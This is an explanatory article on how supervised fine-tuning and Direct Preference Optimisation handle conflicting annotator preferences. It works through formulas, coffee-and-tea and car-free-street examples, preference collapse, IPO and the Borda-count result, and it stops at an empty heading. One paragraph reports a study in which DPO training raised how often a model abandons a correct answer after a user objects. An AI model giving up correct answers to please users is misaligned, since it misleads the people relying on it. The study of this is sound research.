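# Supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimisation when people's preferences conflict

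## The two training methods and what it means for preferences to conflict

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) are two methods of adjusting a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. In SFT, developers train the model on examples of good responses, which makes similar responses more likely. In DPO, they train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one as better, and this raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Developers use both methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and researchers who propose a new way of fitting models to human preferences usually compare it with these two.

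Both methods fit one model to the pooled judgements of many people. If those people mostly agree, pooling cancels out occasional careless answers. But when they really disagree, the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises, determines how their judgements are combined. Neither method's loss function was originally designed to settle disagreements. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that conventional DPO assumes annotators have uniform preferences, and that this often skews the model towards the majority at the expense of minority viewpoints. How far that is true depends on what the labels look like and what counts as neglecting a minority.

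### What each method optimises

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. π(y | x) denotes the probability that the model π gives response y to prompt x. For a given prompt, the probabilities of all responses add up to one, so training that raises the probability of one response must lower the probability of others. A model can therefore give two opposite answers to the same question, one 70% of the time and the other 30%.

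SFT minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the training examples:

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is its example response, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the example, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one marked chosen (y⁺) and the other rejected (y⁻). SFT can use such data by training on the chosen responses and discarding the rejected ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this as a comparison in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, and called it "Preferred-FT".

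Learning from the rejected responses too takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives every response a score s, and takes the chance that someone prefers response A to response B to be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. In this formula, each response has the same score no matter who is judging, so the formula can represent two people with opposite tastes only as randomness in the choices of a single imaginary judge.

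The older way of using preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model, a separate network that learns Bradley–Terry scores from the pairs. Then they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its average score. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after SFT. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

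DPO does without the separate reward model. Its loss, again averaged over the data, is

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

In this formula, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The first ratio is the factor by which the chosen response's probability has changed since training began, and the second is the same factor for the rejected response. β times the log of either ratio is that response's implied reward, which replaces the Bradley–Terry score. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal model.

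The constant β sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the loss function converts this change into a predicted 80% chance that people prefer the chosen response. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 53%, and reaching 80% would require the odds between the two responses to shift about a million-fold. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

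### Why these two became the usual baselines

The main reason is that RLHF takes much more computation. Its common form, which uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a reward model, another network that estimates future rewards, and new responses generated throughout training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that training InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made RLHF the standard, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second.) DPO is much more like SFT. It trains on a fixed dataset, but uses two responses per prompt instead of one and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. In the experiments of *GAW-PO* (2026), which tests a new preference method on about 209,000 pairs, one full training run of a seven-billion-parameter model takes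 roughly 40 GPU-hours, few enough for a university group to do several runs.

DPO also performed well from the start. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO's 57%, each at its best setting. SFT on the chosen responses did not significantly improve the starting model. The largest model tested had six billion parameters, so the results did not prove that DPO would work as well in larger models, but the method was simple enough to spread without a large advantage.

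Researchers can also run SFT, DPO and a new method on the same preference pairs from the same starting model, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the method. Such comparisons have shown that DPO does more than strengthen the effect of SFT. In *Olmo 3*, which covers the Allen Institute for AI's fully open model family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that further SFT on responses from a capable outside model, Qwen3 32B, made their reasoning model worse. The model improved when they paired these same responses with much poorer ones from a tiny model and ran DPO.

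DPO trains a model on whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which can also include differences that nobody meant to teach. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 drops a correct answer after the user objects to it. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage. SFT on the chosen responses alone, which trains the model only to imitate them, produced less than half of that rise. The same disputed labels can therefore teach a model different things depending on the training method.

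### Where developers still use DPO

SFT followed by DPO became the standard open recipe in 2024. Nathan Lambert traces the history in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between two researchers who worked on Olmo 3. Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of SFT and DPO. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute, added a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. Timbers says DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, as developers moved preferences into the reinforcement learning stage. He describes Olmo 3 as an exception.

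Some recent models combine SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning, in different orders. Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, and Ettinger and colleagues observed gains at each stage for their reasoning models. For the largest of these, trying a full range of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run, while the final reinforcement learning took about five days. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of fully open models from October 2026, puts DPO after SFT and reinforcement learning. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that DPO raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. The runs in which the models learned from their own fresh responses each finished in under 12 hours.

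Most of the preference pairs in these projects do not come from people's votes. For the version of Olmo 3 without visible reasoning, Blank and colleagues count 125,000 pairs that take the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. In the Apertus runs just mentioned, the model wrote eight or twelve responses to each prompt, another model scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. These pairs contain no record of people disagreeing. The developers settled any disagreement beforehand, when they picked the judge and wrote its instructions. The problem of conflicting labels arises directly with datasets of human choices, such as the 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic on which Rafailov and colleagues also tested DPO.

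### Three kinds of conflict

Preferences conflict when judgements favour opposite responses to the same or similar prompts. This can happen for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

People may want different things. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work on models that serve people with differing views, gives the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Some residents want broad expansion, some want it with exemptions, and some want to keep the access they have. More careful labelling would not make them agree. People also disagree about things that aren't political. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries from DPO and PPO, two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one of the two systems was much weaker. Some of the remaining disagreement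 must come from inattention and some from differences in taste.

Objectives can conflict even when everyone shares them. Take a request for instructions on opening a locked front door without the key. A detailed answer is more helpful to a locked-out owner, but a guarded answer is more harmless because burglars can ask too. The same annotator will choose the detailed answer if told to reward helpfulness and the guarded one if told to reward harmlessness. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A DPO pair records only one preferred answer, so someone has to decide how to weigh the two objectives before training starts, or else leave contradictory labels in the data.

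Finally, one person may want different things in different situations. A doctor might prefer a two-line answer about a drug interaction during a night shift but a full explanation when preparing a lecture. Both choices are sincere, and they conflict only because the prompt leaves out the situation. Wu and Bodhwani point out that observing the same person repeatedly helps distinguish these shifts from disagreement between people.

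Information about the doctor's situation would resolve the doctor's conflict, but it would not resolve the residents' conflict, which requires a decision about whose view counts and for how much. In anonymous data, which do not record who gave which label, the two cases look the same, with some pairs favouring one response and some favouring the other.

### What would count as success

Whether a model has handled a conflict well depends on the standard, and researchers use several. One is average welfare, the mean over all users of how much each values the model's response. Another is distribution matching, under which the model should give each opinion as often as the population holds it. A third is how well the model serves the worst-served group. Liu and colleagues describe a variant of DPO for this third standard, MinMax-DPO, which minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's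 regret is its shortfall from the best result it could have had.

The car-free streets example shows how these standards can give different results. Wu and Bodhwani suppose that 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% favour expansion with exemptions and 20% favour keeping current access. The following ratings, out of ten, are invented to show how each group might judge a model's answer. Supporters of broad expansion rate an answer in its favour 10, one for exemptions 7 and one for no change 0. Supporters of exemptions rate an answer for their own position 10 and either alternative 4. Those who want to keep current access rate an answer for that position 10, one for exemptions 5 and one for broad expansion 0.

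| How the model answers | Average welfare | Welfare of the worst-served group | Share of answers out of line with the residents' split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always broad expansion (the modal answer) | 6.2 | 0 | 50% |
| Always exemptions | 7.5 | 5 | 70% |
| Each position as often as residents hold it | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Exemptions five times in six, otherwise no change | 6.8 | 5.8 | 53% |

The compromise has the highest average, although fewer than a third of residents put it first. It is also furthest from the residents' split. The model that matches the split exactly has the lowest average of the four because residents often receive an answer that suits someone else. The mixture in the last row is the best fixed mixture for the worst-served group, but it leaves the other groups worse off. Different ratings would change the order, but a method could still meet one standard and fail another.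 A report that DPO "fails under disagreement" therefore means little without a stated standard.

Distribution matching can also look perfect across a population while the model misrepresents every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the model swaps these probabilities. Its answers split evenly across the whole population, as people's do, but are wrong for both groups. Matching is also not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to recognise the misconception without stating it as true in half of its answers.

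A fourth standard is the ability to follow a stated preference. A resident might tell the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the model meets the standard if its answer does so. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this steerable pluralism, and it calls distribution matching distributional pluralism. A model with any of the default behaviours in the table could meet this standard if it changes its answer on request. If every resident stated a view and received an answer to match, they would all be at ten. But many users don't state their preferences, so they get the default answer. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a change in the answer does not prove that it reflects the preference faithfully. A model told to answer for a group may move towards a stereotype of that group and away from what its members want.

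A model can also present several views in one answer instead of picking a side. The *Roadmap* calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society regards as reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for it. Coverage is the share of the views people actually hold that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold. A model can raise coverage by listing every view it can generate, but validity then falls. For an open question about street policy, an answer with several views may serve all three groups tolerably well, but it is less useful to a planner who has asked for one timetable of closures. Only four of the 29 works that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by both aim and population test Overton pluralism.

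## What each loss learns from contradictory labels

When annotators contradict one another, no model can bring either loss to zero. Each loss still has a minimum, and we can calculate how a model trained to that minimum would treat the disagreement. The calculation is short for SFT. For DPO, it starts by deriving the loss from RLHF, which shows how β and the reference model change the weight of each side's votes.

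### From RLHF to the DPO loss

As a formula, RLHF's aim is to make the following average as large as possible, taken over the responses y that the model π itself writes to a prompt x:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward, and the second term is the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from this objective in four steps.

They first find the ideal model. Define

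π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the RLHF objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible π is therefore π* itself. It takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

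Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. The second step avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implied reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt.

In the third step, Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) appears in both and cancels. The chance that someone prefers A to B now depends only on the probabilities that two language models give to A and B:

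P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log[π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the model being trained and choose the model that makes the recorded labels most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss from the previous section.

The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which can fail when people disagree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model have the same optimal policy even when this assumption fails, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Under that condition, the conclusions below about the minimum of DPO's loss also apply to RLHF, although the two methods can behave differently before they reach it.

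### Why opposite labels do not cancel out

Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and a fraction p of them prefer A. Let d be the gap between the implied rewards, A's minus B's. Averaged over the annotators, the DPO loss is

loss(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. The loss falls while the model predicts less support for A than A really has, and rises once it predicts more. The lowest point is where σ(d) = p, which means

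d = log( p / (1 − p) )

This quantity is the log-odds of the preference. It is 0 for an even split, 0.85 for a 70/30 split, 2.2 for 90/10, and infinite if everyone agrees. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a model is free to predict any gap for any pair, the loss is lowest exactly when every gap equals the log-odds.

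Contradictory labels oppose each other, but both sets still affect the best gap. If the 30 labels for B simply removed 30 of the 70 labels for A, the remaining 40 would be unanimous and the best gap would be infinite. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) give a different account in *No Preference Left Behind*, where they write that the two loss terms can "cancel each other out" when the data contain a pair in both orders.

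The DPO gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update, weights each label by how badly the model currently predicts it. At the start the gap is zero and the model gives every label a probability of 50%. The 70% of labels that favour A push the gap up with a strength of 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5), and the 30% that favour B push it down with a strength of 0.15. As the gap widens, the model predicts the first group better and the second group worse, so the upward push weakens and the downward push grows. At a gap of 0.85 both pushes have a strength of 0.21 and the gap stops moving. The minority's labels then have more influence on the updates than they had at the start.

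The margin for a minority label (chosen response minus rejected response) is negative at this resting point, so the negative margins that Yao and colleagues measured on minority pairs do not by themselves show that training failed.

The two pushes are equal from the beginning only when the labels split evenly. These labels still have an effect, because they hold the two responses at the ratio they had in the reference model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with machine translation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They had a seven-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to the training data kept the model closer to the reference model, as the formula predicts,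 but lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference model.

Many developers therefore discard near-ties before DPO. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs of similar quality. This may do little harm in translation, but it is riskier for contested questions, because an even split can mean that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly, and DPO treats both cases the same way. A filter that drops every evenly split pair also discards those on which people strongly disagree.

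### A vote of 70 to 30

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a person asking a model to suggest a drink, where the model can answer coffee or tea. Suppose 100 annotators compare these answers, 70 prefer coffee, and the reference model gives each answer half the time.

SFT on the chosen responses trains on 70 examples of coffee and 30 of tea. If the model suggests coffee with probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7, so the model learns to suggest coffee 70% of the time. It learns the same split from ordinary demonstrations if 70 people write an answer recommending coffee and 30 write one recommending tea. The model's starting probabilities don't appear in the SFT loss, so they don't affect where it is lowest.

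For DPO, the gap in implied rewards settles at 0.85, but the implied reward is β times the log of a probability ratio. Dividing by β gives the result in terms of probabilities, in a form that Chen and colleagues also state:

π(A) / π(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

DPO raises the annotators' odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the model suggests coffee 70% of the time, as the SFT model does. At β = 0.5 the odds are 2.33² = 5.4, so the model suggests coffee 84.5% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds are 2.33¹⁰, or about 4,784, and the model suggests tea about twice in 10,000 answers. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for summarisation, so neither setting would preserve the 70–30 split.

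The starting point matters too, as the shares of coffee at DPO's lowest point show:

| Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee 50%, tea 50% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| Coffee 70%, tea 30% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 99.99% |
| Coffee 10%, tea 90% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% |

The middle row shows what happens when developers run SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the same pairs. The majority's preference then counts twice, once in the reference model and once in the DPO labels. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this order for preference datasets that come without an SFT model, because it brings the reference model closer to the text in the pairs. The bottom row shows the opposite problem, where the reference model rarely suggests coffee even though most annotators prefer it. A large β keeps coffee rare. A small β lets the labels outweigh the reference model but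 also nearly eliminates tea.

DPO therefore averages the labels and then sharpens the result. SFT keeps the mixture, but users may never see it, because developers often run models at a low sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The two drink suggestions differ in only one word, so an SFT model that has learned 70/30 would suggest coffee 84.5% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.98% at 0.1. DPO gives the same figures from an even start. At temperature zero, the SFT model would always suggest coffee. An operator can restore the SFT model's mixture by setting the temperature back to 1, but restoring it in a DPO model trained with β = 0.1 would take a temperature of 10, which would turn the rest of its writing into nonsense.

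Sharpening satisfies more annotators on average. A model that keeps the 70/30 mixture suggests a randomly chosen annotator's preferred drink 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always suggests coffee matches the annotator's preference 70% of the time, but never for the tea drinkers.

### More than two responses

Real prompts have countless possible responses, and the pairs that annotators see depend on which responses somebody sampled. This changes what SFT learns. Suppose that a model writes response y with probability μ(y), that developers draw two responses independently, and that they train on the winner. Response y can enter the training data as the first of the pair or as the second. Each case has probability μ(y) · w(y), where w(y) is the share of comparisons that y wins against random responses from the same model. SFT therefore learns

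π(y) = 2 · μ(y) · w(y)

A comparison between two identical responses counts as half a win. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the same win rate and point out that its average under μ is one half, which is why these probabilities add up to one. In the coffee example, the formula gives 60% because half of independently drawn pairs would contain the same drink twice. Dropping those pairs brings the figure back to 70%.

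When the compared responses are sampled from the model, SFT on the winners can at most double a response's probability, because even a response that won every comparison would be only twice as common among the winners as among all the responses compared. Suppose a model that writes birthday messages produces a plain one 60% of the time, a rhyming one 30% and a funny one 10%. Suppose 80% of people prefer the funny message to either of the others, and people split evenly between the plain and rhyming ones. The funny message then wins 77% of its comparisons, and the others win 47% each. After SFT on the winners, the model produces 56% plain, 28% rhyming and 15% funny messages. The funny message becomes more common but is still the rarest, because the original model seldom produced it and so it appeared in few comparisons.

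With the original model as its reference, DPO produces 46% plain, 23% rhyming and 31% funny messages at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it almost always produces the funny message. So a sampling tendency that SFT preserves has little effect on DPO at its usual settings, as long as each response appears in enough comparisons.

SFT and DPO agree in a special case. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) assume that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. Under that assumption, DPO takes the ratio of each response's frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones, raises it to the power 1/β, and multiplies the reference model's probability for that response by the result. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this gives the distribution of the chosen responses, which is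 also what SFT learns.

The assumption suits datasets in which a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak one writes every rejected response. It doesn't suit votes on a fixed pair of answers, because the rejected answer is always the one the annotator didn't choose. If the chosen and rejected answers were drawn independently with the coffee example's frequencies, coffee would be preferred to tea in 49% of cases and tea to coffee in 9%. Coffee would then win 84.5% of the pairs with different answers, although only 70% of people prefer it.

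With three or more responses, the gaps between scores may also be unable to match all the log-odds at once. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires that 84.5% prefer A to C, because the gaps must add up. In a divided population, the actual share may be different. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network doesn't remove this error, since the restriction comes from using scores. DPO then produces a compromise between the gaps, and Shirali and colleagues show that the implied rewards rank responses by their Borda scores.

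### One label for each pair

The calculations so far assume that many annotators judged the same pair. In most preference datasets, each pair has a single label, so every pair looks unanimous. The log-odds of a unanimous pair are infinite, and a model flexible enough to treat each pair separately can always lower its loss further by widening the gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified this problem. They consider a pair for which 80% of people prefer one response. If there are only a few labels, all of them may favour that response, and DPO's ideal model then never gives the other one, however large β is. Even with three labels per pair, all three would favour the majority's response 51% of the time. They argue that conventional RLHF is less prone to this problem in practice because developers stop training the reward model before its scores become extreme, a safeguard that DPO lacks.

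The effect appears in a toy model that has three possible responses and starts with equal probabilities. The dataset had one label for each pair: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on A at every value of β tested. The penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point had no lasting effect.

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

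IPO loss = ( log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] − 1/(2β) )²

Under IPO, even a single label has a finite target. If the model starts at 50% coffee, one label for coffee with none against it moves the model to 62% at β = 1 and to 99.3% at β = 0.1. In the toy experiment, the IPO-trained model stayed near its starting probabilities when β was large.

IPO also averages contradictory labels, but it does not generally reproduce the split. For votes split 70/30 in favour of coffee and a model that starts at 50/50, the loss is lowest at 55% coffee when β = 1, 60% when β = 0.5 and 88% when β = 0.1. At β = 0.25 the result is 69%, close to the vote, but the same setting gives only 88% when everyone prefers coffee. IPO therefore avoids infinite gaps, but how large the majority appears depends on the developer's choice of β.

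When each pair has only one label, disagreement shows up only across similar prompts. For example, one annotator may prefer coffee when a user asks for a drink to have with breakfast, while another prefers tea when a user asks what to drink in the morning. A model that memorises its training data can fit both labels by suggesting coffee for the first wording and tea for the second. A model that treats the two prompts alike cannot fit both, so its gap moves towards the log-odds of the whole group. The amount of averaging depends on model size, training length and how similar the prompts are. The same applies to SFT, which can also memorise one drink for each wording. If the groups phrase their questions differently, both methods may learn to give each group its own answer without any record of who the annotators were.

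### Probability that moves to a third response

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but not on their combined probability. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three responses to which the reference model gives probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. The only training pair marks the first as better than the second. A model that gives the three responses 20%, 0% and 80% has a DPO loss of zero, although the chosen response is less likely than before and most of the probability is on a response that nobody judged. The SFT loss reaches zero only if the model gives the chosen response 100%.

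Wills and colleagues also note, in general terms, that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. Contradictory labels give the ratio a finite target, but the loss still doesn't determine the pair's total probability. If the drinks model starts from equal probabilities for coffee and tea and trains with β = 1, then 70% coffee and 30% tea is one solution. Another is 7% coffee, 3% tea and 90% something else, perhaps a refusal to recommend any drink. The original RLHF objective would distinguish between these solutions by the reward of the third answer, but that reward can't be learned from pairs that never include the answer.

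Yin and colleagues also observed the effect in training. They trained three code-writing models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 examples. Every 100 updates, they measured the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. SFT raised the probability of the chosen responses. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, and lowered the rejected ones more, whether or not SFT came first. They attribute this fall to what earlier work calls the squeezing effect, in which probability moves to whatever output was already most likely.

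The experiment tested small models on the correctness and efficiency of code, so it does not show how often a model trained on contested opinions gives a third answer instead. It does show that the probability ratio between two opinions can improve without the model expressing either one more often. Researchers have to sample complete answers to measure how often it expresses each.

Yin and colleagues propose adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss, with a weight that changes during training. The SFT term keeps the probability of the chosen responses high. In the drinks example, it would favour a 70/30 mixture, while a DPO term with β = 0.1 would favour almost nothing but coffee, so the weight would again determine how often the model gives the minority's answer.

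### Stopping before the lowest point

Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. At β = 0.1, doing so would move the log-odds of coffee against tea from 0 to 8.5 in a model that starts out equally likely to suggest either. If training stops halfway through that change in log-odds, the model suggests coffee 98.6% of the time. Stopping a quarter of the way through gives 89%, and stopping a tenth of the way through gives 70%, which happens to match the vote. The same dataset and β can therefore produce different mixtures of coffee and tea suggestions, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps.

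For long responses, even the full change can be easy to reach, because small changes to the probability of each token multiply. Making each token in a 200-token response 4.3% more likely multiplies the whole response's probability by about 4,800. However, Wills and colleagues cite experiments in which DPO and similar methods often improved the model's ranking of preferred over rejected responses only modestly, possibly because the reference model's own ranking persists. The percentages at the lowest point of the loss describe where training leads, but only measurements can show how far a given model went.

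### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

In the extreme case, the model practically disregards the minority's preference, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They analyse RLHF, but DPO has the same ideal model. They show that collapse can occur even if the reward model represents the population perfectly, so more or better labels would not prevent it. Collapse has two causes, both visible in the table above: a small β and a lopsided reference model. At β = 0.1, the answer preferred by a majority of more than 70% makes up more than 99% of the model's output. If the reference model never gives a particular answer, no finite reward can make the trained model give it.

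They checked how lopsided reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt from models based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one response nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. This weakens the finding as evidence about opinions, since a short answer can be far more likely than a long one without expressing a more common view.

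Early stopping reduces the distortion, in their view, but cannot remove it, because the target itself is distorted. Their correction changes the target. They drop the reference model from the objective and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The second term rewards variety. By the same argument as in the derivation of DPO, the ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). For two responses, this equals the Bradley–Terry probability, so if the reward model predicts a 70/30 vote, the ideal model produces the two responses in a 70/30 ratio. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty of this type has that property, apart from ones that add terms with no effect on the result. They intend the method, which they call preference matching, only for prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion, and leave open how to identify those prompts.

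The pure version did not work on real text, because almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and a reward for variety spreads probability over them. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344 for the OPT model, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF, and one sample from Llama was mostly the word "thank" repeated. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses that have a reasonably high probability under the reference model, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

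They trained this conditional version with PPO on a public dataset of 112,000 human preferences and measured the mismatch between the model's probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's preferences, where zero is a perfect match. At β = 1 the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In the Llama run, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The mismatch was also smaller at β = 0.1, but the target there is the reward divided by β, which already sharpens the preference, so that result does not show that the model returned to the original split.

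These experiments support the claim that the penalty contributes to the mismatch. They do not test the correction in DPO, and they compare the language model with a reward model trained on pooled labels, not with people. Even a perfect match would hold only between individual responses. Suppose a model can phrase its coffee suggestion in nine ways and its tea suggestion in one, and 70% of annotators prefer each coffee wording to the tea one. Preference matching would set the probabilities of each coffee wording and the tea wording in a 7:3 ratio, so the model would suggest coffee 95% of the time. Matching the annotators' 70/30 split would require grouping the wordings by the view they express before setting the probabilities.

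## The voting rule hidden in DPO

When people compare only two responses, DPO favours whichever one the majority prefers. With three or more, it has to combine many pairwise votes into one ranking, and there are several reasonable ways to do this. DPO uses a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it on each ballot. The equivalent for a language model's response is its Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

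DPO applies this rule although nobody chose it. An and Du (2026) make the same point about preference learning in general in their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

### The Borda theorem

The central result comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't given to the model in training, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. Suppose developers have unlimited labels, every pair of responses comes up equally often, and the Bradley–Terry scores can take any values. Then one response gets a higher Bradley–Terry score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

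The reason is short. Fitting lowers the loss until no change to any single score helps. For response A, that point comes when its predicted win rate, averaged over all alternatives B, equals its actual one:

average of σ(s(A) − s(B)) = average of P(A preferred to B)

The right-hand side is A's Borda score, if a comparison of A with itself counts as half a win. The left-hand side compares s(A) with the same list of scores for every response A, so it depends only on s(A) and increases with it. Responses with higher Borda scores therefore get higher fitted scores. The fit can be wrong about every individual pair as long as each response's average matches the data.

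Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to DPO, where the implied reward takes the place of the score. They also drop the condition that every pair comes up equally often. The random alternative in the Borda score then comes from the distribution the developers used to pick responses for comparison.

The theorem determines only the order of the implied rewards. As with two responses, the final probabilities also depend on β and the reference model. In real training, each prompt has few comparisons and one network has to generalise across prompts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this obscures the underlying rule.

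In a small simulation, Shirali and colleagues arranged 40 possible responses in a circle and created three equally common groups whose favourites lay ten places apart. Average reward was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO, trained on a large set of simulated labels, preferred the middle one and largely followed the Borda order.

### Why strong preferences count for little

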